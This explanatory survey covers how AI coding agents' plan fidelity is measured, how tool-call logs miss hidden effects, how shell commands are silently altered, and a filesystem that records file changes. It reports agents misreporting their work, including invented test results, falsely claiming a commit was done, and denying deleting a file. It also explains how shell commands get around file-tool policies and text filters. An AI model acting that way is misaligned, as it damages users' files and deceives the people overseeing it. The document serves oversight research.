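# When an AI agent's tool-call log understates what it did: measuring plan fidelity by effects

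## How plan fidelity is scored from tool calls

Plan fidelity is the degree to which what an AI agent did matches its plan. An agent here is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. A plan is an ordered set of steps towards the task's goal. Some agents write their own plan before they begin, while others receive one from their developers. A coding agent, for instance, may have standing instructions to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, fix it and then test the fix.

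In most agents, nothing forces the model to follow the plan. The plan is text in the model's input, and the model chooses each action based on its whole input, so whether its actions match the plan has to be measured. Researchers want to distinguish runs where the agent worked out a solution from runs where it repeated one memorised in training. People who approve a plan before an agent starts want to know that the agent carried it out and did nothing else significant.

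Published measures of plan fidelity mostly treat the agent's tool calls as the evidence of what it did. These calls are easy to collect and read, but a single call can set off many actions that the log may not show.

### The agent loop and its records

A harness is the program that runs an agent. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a loop that takes a user's input and uses a language model to produce either replies or tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the model to the harness, such as a file edit or a shell command (a line of text that the operating system's command interpreter carries out). The harness executes the call and returns the result to the model. This loop can repeat many times before the user gets a reply, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* mentions the possibility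 of hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The call log is the ordered record of tool calls and returned results, and call-level alignment is the matching of plan steps to entries in that log.

An effect is a change or access that an action caused, for example a file written, a process started, a secret read or a message sent. Programs cause most effects through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file or a network connection. Because the operating system handles these requests, it can keep an effect log, a record made outside the model. Many harnesses run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment. An observer can also save a copy or summary of that environment (a state snapshot) at two different times and compute the difference between them (a state diff). Attribution means establishing which call, process or agent caused an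 observed effect.

In its engineering guidance on evaluating agents, the AI company Anthropic similarly distinguishes the transcript (the complete record of a run) from the outcome (the final state of the environment). A flight-booking agent may tell the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Outcomes are narrower than effects. An agent that deletes a file and then restores it leaves the final state unchanged, as does an agent that reads a password, but a person checking the plan would want to know about both actions.

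A call log can understate a run in four ways. A shell command may run a script that changes files the command does not name. A call to a code interpreter may run a block of Python that takes several actions but appears as one log entry. An agent may start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of its task, and the subagent's calls may be logged separately or not at all. Another program or a person may also change the environment between two calls, so that a planned call has an effect that was not in the plan.

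### From calls to phases

The most fully specified call-level measure comes from a study of coding agents. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, scored 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source harness that lets a language model search, edit and run code in a software repository. The tasks were real bug reports from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Four models took part (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small), under eight versions of the plan. The default plan has four phases:

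- Navigate (N): search for, open and read the files relevant to the bug report.
- Reproduce (R): write a new test that fails on the faulty code.
- Patch (P): edit the application code to fix the bug.
- Validate (V): run the reproduction test and new tests on the patched code.

A program assigns each logged action to a phase, turning the run into a string of letters that can be compared with the plan's string, N R P V. Creating or running a new test counts as Reproduce before any edit to the application code and as Validate afterwards. Running the repository's existing tests counts as regression testing, which is not part of the default plan. Dependency checks and similar housekeeping are labeled General.

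This labelling builds on Graphectory, a method that *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced for turning an agent's log into a graph of actions. Graphectory labels each action using the command's name, whether the file it touches is a test file, and whether an earlier action has already patched the code. For example, a call to Python or to the test runner pytest counts as validation if it follows a patch and as bug localisation otherwise. Each node of the graph also stores the result the model received, but the labelling procedure does not use that result.

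Graphectory separates commands that an agent chains together in one call into distinct actions, a more careful method than counting log entries. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) describes the software that does this, which parses the text of the shell command before it assigns phases. When an agent types Python code directly into a command (a heredoc), Liu and colleagues' program also parses that code and looks for environment setup, file modifications and test logic, using signals such as assertions and the import of testing libraries.

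This procedure uses only the text in the log. The parser can find a file write that is written out in a heredoc, but if the heredoc runs a program already stored in the repository, the parser has only the program's name, not its contents. The context rule can then mislabel later steps. If such a program edits the application code early in a run, the procedure still treats the code as unpatched and labels the next new test Reproduce, although the same rule applied to what happened would give Validate.

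### The four scores

Let Φ be the set of phases in the plan, m the number of those phases, and S the set of phases that appear in the run. Liu and colleagues define three component scores and an overall score.

Plan phase compliance (PPC) is the share of planned phases that appear at least once:

PPC = |Φ ∩ S| / |Φ|

Plan order compliance (POC) is the share of planned phases that appear in the right relative order. For each phase, in the order of the plan, one writes down the position at which it first occurs in the run. LIS is the length of the longest increasing subsequence of these numbers, that is, the most numbers one can keep, without rearranging them, so that each is larger than the one before:

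POC = LIS(i₁, …, iₘ) / m

Plan phase fidelity (PPF), which is narrower than plan fidelity in general, falls when the run contains kinds of phase that the plan lacks:

PPF = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ S|

Plan compliance (PC) is the geometric mean of the three:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

Because the components are multiplied, a high value on one cannot fully make up for a low value on another. All four scores reach 1 when the run contains every planned phase, in order, and no other phases. Returning to an earlier phase does not lower the scores, since POC uses only the first occurrence of each phase.

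Two of the paper's cases show how the scores are calculated. In one run, the agent wrote reproduction tests before it started to navigate at step 5. N, R, P and V first occurred at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. The longest increasing subsequence is 1, 8, 10, so POC is 3/4. In another run, the agent went straight from navigation to patching and then submitted. It covered two of four phases, so PPC is 0.5. POC is also 0.5, PPF is 1, and PC is about 0.63.

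On the default plan, Devstral-small went through the planned phases in order very consistently but added others. DeepSeek-V3 had a PPF of 0.99, meaning its calls almost never received an out-of-plan label, but it often skipped phases or took them out of order. Higher compliance was associated with solved bugs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, while the authors found no significant relation for the other two models. They recommend treating compliance as a signal about the process and warn against maximising it, since an agent may have good reason to depart from a plan. These findings are about labels on calls, and the study did not set out to examine whether the programs DeepSeek-V3 ran kept equally close to the plan.

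How out-of-plan actions are scored also depends heavily on the mapping. Liu and colleagues give opening a pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a shared repository) as an example of an action that should lower PPF. Yet when they added regression testing to the plan, PPF was 1.00 for all four models, on both solved and unsolved bugs. At least one of those runs probably included a dependency check or something similar, so actions labelled General apparently do not count toward the score. That would mean an unplanned action lowers PPF only if someone has foreseen it and given it its own letter.

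### How far the labels can be trusted

To test the mapping, two authors labelled 320 actions by hand without seeing the program's labels. The sample contained the first occurrence of each planned phase in 20 runs from each of the four models. The two authors and the program agreed with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.99. This statistic measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

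This is strong evidence that the program labels calls as people do. But the sample consists of actions from planned phases, so it provides little evidence about the out-of-plan labels that PPF depends on. Four phases from each of 80 runs make exactly 320, which implies that every sampled run contained all four phases, although several of the models often skipped one. First occurrences may also be easier to label than the later, messier parts of a long run.

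The larger limit is that the agreement covers only the labels given to calls, not their effects. If an agent runs a file named as a reproduction test that also deletes a directory, two people and a program can all label the call Reproduce. Their kappa would be 1, and the score would not reflect the deletion. Testing the mapping against effects would require a record of what each of the 320 actions changed, which the validation did not include.

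### Matching declared steps in order

Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measure fidelity to plans that the agent wrote itself. In the condition that matters most here, the model writes a plan for the task, and a general-purpose agent loop then runs with that plan in its input. A rule-based verifier compares the plan with the actions:

1. It removes text from the plan that describes no action.
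2. It matches each remaining step to an executed action, using rules for each benchmark about the intent of the step and its target.
3. It looks for an assignment that keeps the steps in their declared order. Dynamic programming searches across the whole run, so an early match cannot block a better one later.
4. It passes the run only if every step it can score has a match. Extra actions between the matched ones are allowed.

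On three of the four benchmarks, which cover household tasks, web browsing and bug fixing, 12.1% to 44.6% of runs kept the declared structure across three models in the detailed results (the abstract gives the range as 22–45%). On ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent types commands, 36.5–49.6% of runs with four or five planned steps kept the structure, compared with 4.8–21.4% of runs with six or seven. Part of that drop comes from the scoring method, because a single unmatched step fails the whole run and longer plans have more steps that could go unmatched.

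The verifier and PPF treat unplanned actions differently. Liu and colleagues lower the score when an agent performs a kind of phase that was not in the plan, at least where the mapping provides for it. Under the rules of Oota and colleagues, an agent that carries out every declared step in order passes even if it also wipes a disk.

The verifier also does not check whether a matched action had any effect. Oota and colleagues state that it measures whether structure is preserved, and that they evaluate separately whether an action changed the environment. In one of their sample runs, the task is to put two pillows on a sofa. The action list has the agent take the second pillow from the armchair, walk to the sofa with the first one, return to the armchair and take the second pillow again. It also has the agent put the first pillow on the sofa and, in the next line, move the same pillow to the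 same sofa. Some of these commands probably failed, but the list does not show which. A matcher can pair "take the second pillow" with either attempt.

Oota and colleagues then asked two people to judge independently whether the actions in 100 ALFWorld runs preserved the declared plan. The two agreed on 71% of the runs, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. The verifier's kappa with each of them was 0.31 and 0.34. The researchers take this to mean that the verifier disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. That is a fair reading, but it also means the study has no firm standard for judging whether the verifier is right.

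The gap between 0.99 and 0.35 reflects a difference in the tasks. Liu and colleagues asked which of a few phases a single action belonged to, and chose actions that the plan provided for. Oota and colleagues asked for one verdict on whether a whole run followed a free-text plan, where a step such as "look around and identify the location of a pillow" may correspond to several actions or to none. Judging a whole run is harder than labelling a single call, even when both judges have the same complete list of actions, and a better record of effects would not remove that difficulty.

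### Coarser and looser measures

Some measures use less of the call log than this. *One Step at a Time* (2026) tests whether agents follow standard operating procedures and computes adherence as the share of expected tools that the agent called. It counts a run as adherent if that share is at least half, a threshold chosen to avoid penalizing correct runs on procedures with several branches. It also reports how often runs follow the most common sequence of tool names. Tool names reveal much about an agent's actions when it has many narrow tools, such as one that looks up a customer and another that issues a refund. They reveal very little when a coding agent does most of its work through a shell, because listing a directory and deleting it are both calls to the same tool.

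A language model can also act as the judge. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a model the record of a run and ask it to score plan adherence, among other qualities. They note that existing commercial tools compare the record with an expected sequence of tool calls, which can penalise valid runs that took another route. Their judges found 267 of the 281 errors that human annotators had marked in a test set of multi-agent research runs. Such a judge can use the results returned to the agent as well as the calls. Those results sometimes include evidence of an effect, such as an error message or a list of changed files, but the judge still depends on what the program printed.

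In the same study's coding data, the agent worked mainly through a single Python tool and wrote no explicit plan into its record, so Jia and colleagues did not score its plan adherence.

### One run scored twice

A constructed example shows how much a score based on tool calls can differ from one based on effects. An agent with the plan N R P V makes four tool calls. Its reproduction script starts a helper program already in the repository, which edits the application code before the test runs. Its validation script starts another program, which pushes the code to a remote server after the tests finish. Neither command contains the source code of the program its script starts. X stands for the push, which isn't part of any planned phase.

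| Tool call | Label from the call | Effects, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Open the file named in the bug report | N | N |
| Run the reproduction script | R | P, R |
| Edit the application code | P | P |
| Run the validation script | V | V, X |

The tool calls are N, R, P, V. Every phase is present and in the right order, and nothing falls outside the plan, so PPC, POC, PPF and PC are all 1.

The effects, in order, are N, P, R, P, V, X. All four planned phases still occur, so PPC remains 1. The first occurrences of N, R, P and V are now at positions 1, 3, 2 and 5. The longest increasing subsequence has length three (for instance, 1, 3, 5), so POC is 3/4. The run contains five kinds of phase and the plan has four, so PPF is 4/5. PC is the cube root of 1 × 0.75 × 0.8, or about 0.84.

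Even this figure is too high, because it is based on labeling the reproduction test R, although that test ran after an edit to the application code. Under the context rule of Liu and colleagues, the test would count as Validate, leaving the run with no reproduction phase. PPC and POC would then both be 3/4, PPF would stay at 4/5, and PC would be about 0.77.

Scoring by effects thus lowers the score, but the score is still a poor measure of how serious the departure was, because PPF counts kinds of phase. If the agent had followed the plan exactly and then run the repository's existing tests, a useful precaution that GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small often took, PPF would be 4/5 and PC about 0.93. Both scores would be the same if it had instead finished by pushing private code to a stranger's server, whether once or fifty times. An agent that only skipped the reproduction test would have a lower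 PC, about 0.83.

Liu and colleagues wanted to know how plans shape bug repair, and equal weights are defensible for that purpose. They also say that actions beyond the plan are not necessarily bad. Someone who uses the score to oversee an agent would also need a list of the unplanned effects, to see which one accounts for the missing fifth of the score.

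## Shell commands altered between the agent and the program

All of these scores depend on the logged command being the one that ran. But a harness inserts the model's text into its own command line, a shell interprets the result, and the operating system passes the arguments to the program. Any of these stages may alter a character, while the log keeps the original.

Suppose a plan calls for deleting every line of a file that contains a backslash followed by another character. The agent issues the correct command, `sed -i '/\\./d' notes.txt`. In the pattern language of sed, a text-editing program, two backslashes stand for one literal backslash and the dot stands for any character. If some stage between the agent and sed merges the two backslashes into one, sed receives `/\./d` and deletes every line that contains a full stop. It prints nothing and exits with a success status. Anyone comparing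 the call log with the plan would count the step as done.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often shell commands are altered between the agent and the program. They took commands from real working sessions and compared what the agent sent with what each stage received. They were testing for intent-execution correspondence, their term for when the executed action matches the action the emitted call denotes.

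### Correspondence and the first divergence

Yang and colleagues define "intent" narrowly, as what the emitted call means under the shell or argument rules that the tool's description gives the model. For a shell command, the intended action *a* consists of the program to run, its arguments in order, the operators that join commands, the working directory, the relevant environment variables and the input. If the model forgets a closing quote and the harness delivers the faulty text unaltered, the call still corresponds to the intent, and they count its failure as a generation error.

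The call travels along an execution path Π, which is a sequence of hops. At each hop, one side writes the call out and the other side parses it. Let rᵢ be the action that the receiver at hop i parses. The path corresponds when rᵢ = a at every hop. Otherwise, the first divergence is the earliest hop at which the two differ:

FD(a, Π) = min{ i : rᵢ ≠ a }

The definition specifies the earliest hop because a change there can hide changes at later hops. Some harnesses on Windows append the agent's command to the command line that starts PowerShell, which can alter the command at two hops. Yang and colleagues found 69 benchmark failures caused by this. Repairing only the earlier hop resolved 31 of them, repairing only the later hop resolved none, and repairing both resolved all 69.

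### The five hops

A shell command passes through these hops in order:

1. Tool serialization: the harness decodes the model's structured call into a string.
2. Host wrapper: the harness puts that string into a command line that starts a shell, often with setup commands of its own.
3. Shell parse: the shell splits the text into programs, arguments and operators.
4. Process interface: the shell starts a program, and the operating system hands over the arguments.
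5. Target parser: the program interprets its arguments, which may themselves be code.

Linux passes a program its arguments as a list, whereas Windows passes them as one string that the program has to split. PowerShell therefore joins the arguments into a single string with spaces between them, according to Microsoft's *about_Parsing*. This can remove quotation marks that belong to the data.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the problem occurs earlier, at the host wrapper. On Windows, its Bash tool starts Git Bash, a port of the Unix shell that depends on a compatibility layer, the MSYS2 runtime. On Unix, the calling shell removes quotes and expands wildcards before starting a program. According to Git's *mingw* (2019), a note attached to a code change, the MSYS2 runtime tries to imitate this on Windows, where the quoting rules are different. The runtime therefore interprets the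 command line before Bash parses it.

### Four ways to change a command

Yang and colleagues group the changes into four mechanisms.

- Quote consumption: a second parse removes quotation marks that belonged to the data. An agent runs `node -e 'console.log("test")'`, and the program receives `console.log(test)`, which refers to a variable instead of printing a word. The Azure command-line documentation has a similar case in *quoting-issues-with-powershell.md*, where `{"key": "value"}` arrives as `{key: value}` and is no longer valid JSON.
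- Re-expansion: a receiver gives special meaning to text that should have stayed literal. If a harness types `echo "!x"` into an interactive Bash session, Bash looks for the latest command in its history that began with x. When it finds none, it reports an error and drops the line.
- Truncation: a receiver cuts the command short. The Windows shell cmd.exe ends a command at its first line break, so if `python -c "` is followed by a program on the next lines, Python runs an empty program.
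- Arity change: an argument disappears or splits in two. An agent runs `mytool '' new.txt` with an empty first argument. Windows PowerShell 5.1 drops the empty one, and `new.txt` takes its place.

The MSYS2 runtime also truncates quoted arguments at 8,186 units (roughly characters). Houder (2014) reported the same limit on the mailing list of Cygwin, a related project, and found that it did not apply to unquoted arguments. Yang and colleagues put the merging of backslash pairs, as in the sed example, in the same category as truncation.

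### Recording what a hop received

Rerunning thousands of recorded commands would be dangerous, and the results would differ because the files have since changed. Yang and colleagues kept each harness's way of launching a command but put a "witness" at the receiving end, which reports what arrived and executes nothing. Bash loads the file named in the environment variable BASH_ENV before it runs a command string. The Bash witness is that file, so it captures the command after the wrapper has handled it and before Bash runs it. The PowerShell witness parses the script without running it, then starts a probe in place of each program to record the arguments passed to it.

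A command's text can change without changing what the command does. Inside double quotes, Bash reads `a\b` and `a\\b` as the same word, so converting one into the other before it reaches Bash does no harm. Yang and colleagues used the receiver's own parser to break the sent and received texts into operators, words and embedded input, then compared the results. Two annotators independently judged pairs of sent and received texts and agreed on 115 of them. The parser-based comparison matched the reference labels on all 115, while plain string comparison wrongly flagged 15 of the 35 pairs in which the action was unchanged. In a separate test, the researchers altered command texts in 297 ways, and the parser-based comparison caught all 262 alterations that changed what Bash did.

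### How often commands changed on Windows

The main collection contains 47,828 shell calls from 261 sessions in which six developers at one company used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over 11 weeks. Yang and colleagues focused on "exposed" calls, which they selected by their text alone. A Bash command is exposed if it has at least 1,000 characters or contains a heredoc or two backslashes in a row. A PowerShell command is exposed if it passes certain kinds of constant arguments to an external program, such as arguments containing a space or a double quote.

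Of the 7,491 exposed calls to Claude Code's Bash tool, 902 (12.0%) changed between the agent and the program. The rate was 67.0% for calls with a backslash pair and 100% for calls of 8,000 characters or more. Across both harnesses and both shells, 1,199 of 11,982 exposed calls (10.0%) changed, or about 2.5% of all shell calls in the collection. The true share is probably higher, because the replay used the shortest wrapper each harness generates, and longer wrappers leave less room for the command.

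Of the 663 altered backslash calls that ran before the researchers installed their repair, 535 (80.7%) returned neither an error flag nor a message about parsing or quoting. All 11 truncated calls from the same replay failed with an error. Yang and colleagues say the 535 calls ran the wrong action, which is accurate under their definition, but a wrong action need not cause harm. For example, a search pattern that has lost a backslash may still find the intended line. The study did not check what the 535 commands left behind.

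Agents that avoid the shell can run into similar problems. Of 22 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, 10 changed at least one test value. One server that fetches web pages changed a backslash in an address to a forward slash and reported success.

### Linux, and how far the Windows rates carry

Most harnesses on Linux pass the command to Bash as a separate argument, and there Yang and colleagues found no changes at all.

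| Commands replayed | Number | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Git Bash on Windows | 7,491 exposed | 902 (12.0%) |
| Claude Code, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,407 exposed | 125 (5.2%) |
| Codex, PowerShell 5.1 | 2,084 exposed | 172 (8.3%) |
| Two outside developers, Windows | 657 exposed | 7 (1.1%) |
| Nine developers, Linux | 4,012 | 0 |
| Outside developers' Codex sessions, Linux | 161,214 | 0 |

Linux commands did change when the harness handled the text in some other way first. The clearest case is Terminus-2, a harness that types commands into an interactive Bash session. Yang and colleagues searched 4,434 public benchmark runs by Terminus-2 and a related harness and found 245 batches of keystrokes with a tab or an exclamation mark that Bash might expand. Of these, 186 changed when the researchers replayed them. OpenHands, which escapes special characters before passing commands to Bash,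 altered 34 commands in a test collection. SWE-ReX altered 13, 12 of them without an error. It runs commands for SWE-agent, the harness in Liu and colleagues' study of plan compliance. Yang and colleagues' statement that "all 10 measured harnesses change a call" is true, but for some harnesses the evidence is a handful of test values chosen to be difficult.

The 12.0% is not a general rate for agents on Windows. The exposed Bash calls came from 39 sessions at one company, and the outside developers' rate was about a tenth of the company's. How often a call changes depends on how often people ask for work that involves backslashes or long embedded programs.

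It also depends on software versions. Microsoft changed how PowerShell passes quotes and empty arguments to programs in version 7.3, but the study measured version 5.1. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code no longer requires Git Bash and uses PowerShell when Bash is absent. This moves the risk from one hop to another. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a fix in a December 2026 version, released after the study appeared. On two of Anthropic's subscription plans, Claude Code on Windows now either passes long Bash commands whole or refuses them with a message. The fix addresses truncated commands, which usually caused a visible error anyway, rather than merged backslashes.

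### From an altered command to a failed task

A replay can show that a command changed, but not that the change made the task fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had isolated the change's effect on the task two months earlier in *QuoteBench*. They gave models 56 small tasks, such as writing an exact line of text to a file, and stored each model's Bash reply. They ran each reply twice, once directly and once through an additional parser that did not escape quotes, and checked the final state of the files.

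Because the reply was identical, any difference came from the path between the agent and the program. Success fell by 55.4 to 73.2 percentage points across eight model configurations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it fell from 94.6% to 30.4%. When the researchers told that model about the additional parser and let it write new replies, it reached 91.1%. The small gap between 94.6% and 91.1% understates the parser's effect because the model was compensating for it. Two of the eight configurations did not compensate at all.

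Li and colleagues chose payloads full of quotes and special characters for 42 of the 56 tasks, so these figures don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary work. But the added parser is realistic. Sending the same replies through a real ssh connection, which runs commands on another machine, gave the same loss for seven configurations and differed by one task for the eighth. Between 23.4% and 47.0% of the failing commands returned an exit code of zero, which conventionally signals success, so a call log that records exit codes would show no error for those commands.

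Yang and colleagues built a benchmark, IEC-Bench, from changes they had seen in real use. It includes 67 pairs of tasks that differ in one piece of text, with only one task in each pair triggering a change, and 135 chains in which later calls depend on earlier results. In another test, 13 models had to make a Git commit whose message contained quotation marks. Every model wrote a correct command, but the intended message reached the repository in only 1 of 39 runs. In 19 runs, the agent reported that it had finished although the commit was wrong.

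### Who gets the blame

When an altered command fails, the error message refers to the agent's own text. To find the real cause, Yang and colleagues first parse what the agent sent, without executing it. If it does not parse, the model made the mistake. If it parses but reaches the receiver changed, the failure was caused somewhere between the agent and the receiver. If it arrives intact and then starts another interpreter that fails, they call the failure nested.

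Of the company's calls, 426 failed with a Bash or Python parse error. The procedure attributed 306 of these failures to the path, 84 to the model and 36 to nested interpreters. Agents recovered from 162 of the 306 by retrying, gave up on 30 after retries and never retried the other 114.

The researchers then tested whether language models could identify the cause of a failure from the run's record. Two people labeled a sample of production failures and agreed on 102, of which the path had caused 56. A judge that read the whole record at once attributed 97 of the 102 to the agent's model and none to the path. Two other judging procedures attributed nearly half of the failures to the path, but they were right about as often as chance would predict. Yang and colleagues' procedure identified 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path.

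The paper's abstract presents the 95.1% as a share of "the production failures", which is too broad. The figure comes from one judging procedure on 102 failures that had already produced an error. The researchers sampled separately within each of their procedure's verdicts, so the mix of failures does not match production. The judge was also an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. A stronger one might do better, for example by detecting that some error messages cite a line number beyond the end of the agent's command, which suggests that the wrapper added text. In many cases, though, the record has no such clue, and no judge can determine from it what the shell received.

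### Repairing the path

INTACT, the repair that Yang and colleagues propose, sends the command through a channel that the faulty hop does not parse. It may write the command to a file that the shell then loads, or encode the whole script so that it contains no quotes for the wrapper to remove. Where no such channel exists, INTACT refuses the call and reports to the agent what was not executed. Adding more quotation marks works poorly because the next parser may remove those too. In one test, requoting every argument fixed only 3 of 30 deliberately introduced faults.

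On IEC-Bench, the researchers held the agent's recorded actions fixed and repaired only the hop they had identified. Of the 173 failures that involved a changed call, 137 (79.2%) then passed. None of the 187 failures without a changed call passed, which is good evidence that the repair did not help for some unrelated reason. INTACT has also run in a commercial product, but the 79.2% comes from the benchmark.

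In Claude Code, INTACT's repair replaces a long command with an instruction to load a file and keeps the command's first line as a comment in the transcript. A program that labels steps from that transcript would then have less text to work with, unless it can also read the file or the original call.

### A correct call can still break the plan

When a command is silently changed, the call still matches the plan step but the action does not. In the sed example, a list of modified files would not reveal the problem, because the agent was supposed to modify `notes.txt`. The change would show up in the operating system's record of the arguments sed received, or in a comparison of the file's contents before and after.

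A change that causes a visible error can distort the measurement in the opposite direction. The agent believes its command was wrong and rewrites it. Li and colleagues note that a common response is to write and run a temporary script. The log then contains actions the plan never mentioned, and a reader would think the agent had chosen to depart from the plan when it was trying to carry out the planned step. A comparison of how well two models follow plans would need to launch both models' commands in the same way, or the results could reflect differences in the harness.

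Yang and colleagues treat the emitted call as the intent, so their results do not show whether any call served the agent's plan. An agent told to repair a test might delete it instead, and if the deletion command reaches the program unaltered, the call and what the program received correspond perfectly. The measurement also stops once the program has parsed its arguments, so it misses the effects of any script the command then runs, which may not be apparent from the command's text.

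## Build scripts that change files the command does not name

Build tools often run scripts that the agent's command does not name. For example, `make` looks up a named target in a project's Makefile and runs the commands listed there. If an agent runs `make package`, the call log contains those two words, but the Makefile may start a script that starts another script, and any of them can delete files. The model receives only what these programs print.

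Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, built YoloFS to record such changes. This filesystem sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem and reports which files each command changed. To find out what existing safeguards miss, the researchers also collected public reports of agents misusing files.

### 290 reports of misuse

The 290 reports date from 2024 to 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Most are GitHub issues (205), and the others come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action and the agent had performed it correctly. They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed damage, 49 exploits that demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated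 impact. Their figures on the damage and on how agents reacted cover the 207 incidents and exploits.

In a May 2026 preprint, one of several versions of the paper, Zhong and colleagues say they analysed 100 reports by hand to define the labels. An AI agent then used the definitions to check the manual labels and propose labels for the other 190 reports. The researchers reviewed its output and revised the definitions. They give no measure of agreement between labellers, so it is hard to tell how much the figures depend on their reading of the reports.

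The same preprint attributes 65% of all damage to shell commands. The agent's reaction was clear in 152 reports. In 68% of these, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, in 21% it recognised the damage and apologised, and in 11% it made false claims, such as inventing test results. Someone who relied on the agent's account would have learned of the damage in only about a fifth of these cases.

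Public reports are a biased sample, which Zhong and colleagues do not discuss. People can only report damage they have noticed, so 83% is probably too high an estimate of how often users notice agent damage immediately. The bias could move the 68% figure in either direction. Users have little reason to report a mistake that the agent noticed and repaired, and leaving out those cases would make agents look less aware than they are. But the reports also omit damage that neither the agent nor the user noticed, and counting it would raise the share of unaware agents.

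The 65% figure has a similar problem. A bad edit made with a file tool is often easy to undo, so users may report it less often than a bad shell command. The figure is also a share of the damage, so without knowing how much of their work agents did through the shell, we cannot tell whether a shell command is more likely to cause damage than a file edit. The reports do show that shell damage is common enough to matter and that agents often fail to mention it.

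### Safeguards built for file tools

Most coding agents can change files through the shell or through file tools, which read, write or edit a file named in the call. Users can often set a policy for the file tools, such as requiring the agent to ask before writing outside the project. In 77 of the 290 reports, such a policy did not apply to the shell. Agents often have no file tool for moving, copying or renaming files, so they have to use the shell. Even where a file tool exists, the agent can use the shell instead. If the policy stops it from reading a file with the read tool, it can print the file with the shell command `cat`.

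Many harnesses also check the text of a shell command before running it. Zhong and colleagues examined the code and documentation of six harnesses and found that four came with at least 75 filter rules each. More than 50 reports still describe agents and attackers getting around a policy. For instance, a rule that matches the deletion command `rm` does not stop a Python program that deletes the same files with Python's own functions. These filters depend on the command's text, as the phase labels of Liu and colleagues do, and the text `make package` contains nothing for them to match.

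Asking the user to approve each command does not solve this, because the user sees the same command text, which does not name the files the script will change. Zhong and colleagues linked 31 reports to approvals in which the user could not tell what the command would do.

Undo functions have a similar gap. Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub Copilot recorded changes made through their file tools, but not changes made by shell commands. Gemini CLI and OpenCode relied on Git, but an agent can destroy uncommitted work with Git's own commands. Codex had no undo function. In 22 reports, the user had no record from which to review or restore the files. In one of them, Claude Code deleted the specification it was working from and then claimed to know nothing about it.

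These findings describe software from early 2026, but newer harnesses can have the same gap. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness to compare design choices. When an agent edits a file with a file tool, the harness adds the file to a list of changed files. The description of the shell tool, which the model reads, warns that it "does NOT track which files the shell touched" and suggests running `git status` or `git diff` afterwards. These commands cover only the repository, and by default `git status` leaves out files that Git is set to ignore, which often include the `.env` file where developers keep passwords.

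Fan and colleagues also tested agents that had no file tools and did all their general work through the shell. In that setup, the list of changed files stays empty whatever the agent does. Yet their largest model, Nemotron-3 550B, solved 69.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way, compared with 65.8% when it also had file tools. Mistral-Medium-3.5 fell from 68.6% to 45.4% without them. Models that were good with the shell also cost substantially less to run in the shell-only setup. Developers whose model is good with the shell therefore have a practical reason to choose the setup in which the harness records the fewest file changes.

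### From a command to a list of changed files

YoloFS does not try to predict a command's effects from its text. It lets the command run and records the changes when programs ask the operating system to make them:

1. The harness passes each shell command to YoloFS, which runs it with its own view of the computer's files in place of the ordinary one.
2. When a program opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, the staging layer, and sends the writes to the copy. If a program deletes a file, YoloFS marks the path as deleted but keeps the original. Later commands see the changed version.
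3. YoloFS adds a record to a journal whenever a program stages, renames or deletes a path. The record includes what the path pointed to before.
4. When the command finishes, YoloFS shows the agent which files it created, modified or deleted.
5. YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command, and the agent can return to any earlier one. The journal keeps the abandoned changes, so the user can still inspect them.
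6. The user reviews the staged changes and either commits them to the ordinary filesystem or discards them. YoloFS rejects any attempt by the agent to commit them itself.

The summary in step 4 lists net changes. Let before(p) be the state of path p when the command starts and after(p) its state when the command ends. The summary is then the set of paths whose state differs:

Δ = { p : before(p) ≠ after(p) }

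YoloFS takes before(p) from the first journal record for that path and finds after(p) by replaying the command's records. It doesn't have to compare the whole disk before and after each command.

Each command has its own summary of file changes, so an observer can compare those changes with the command's entry in the call log. A single diff at the end of the run would show that a file was gone, but not which of the agent's commands had deleted it. Changes can still be matched to the wrong command if a background process outlives the command that started it and writes files during the next one.

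The paper's build-pkg test task shows the difference between the two records. The user asks Claude Code to package a project with 41 lines of code. The agent runs the obvious command, which works through a Makefile and a chain of scripts.

| Record | What it contains for this step |
|---|---|
| Call log | `make package` |
| YoloFS summary | `src/` deleted, `README.md` deleted, `LICENSE` deleted |

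If the agent's plan had a step "build the package", call-level alignment would match that step to `make package` and flag no problem. But the YoloFS summary lists three deletions that no step of the plan mentions, including deletion of the whole source directory.

In the experiment, Claude Code saw the summary and immediately returned to the previous snapshot. It then read the Makefile and scripts and found where the deletions came from. Reading them first would also have worked, as Copilot did on this task before asking the user whether to run the command. But to rely on this, an agent would need to read every script in the chain before every build, and some programs come without source code.

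### Eleven commands with hidden effects

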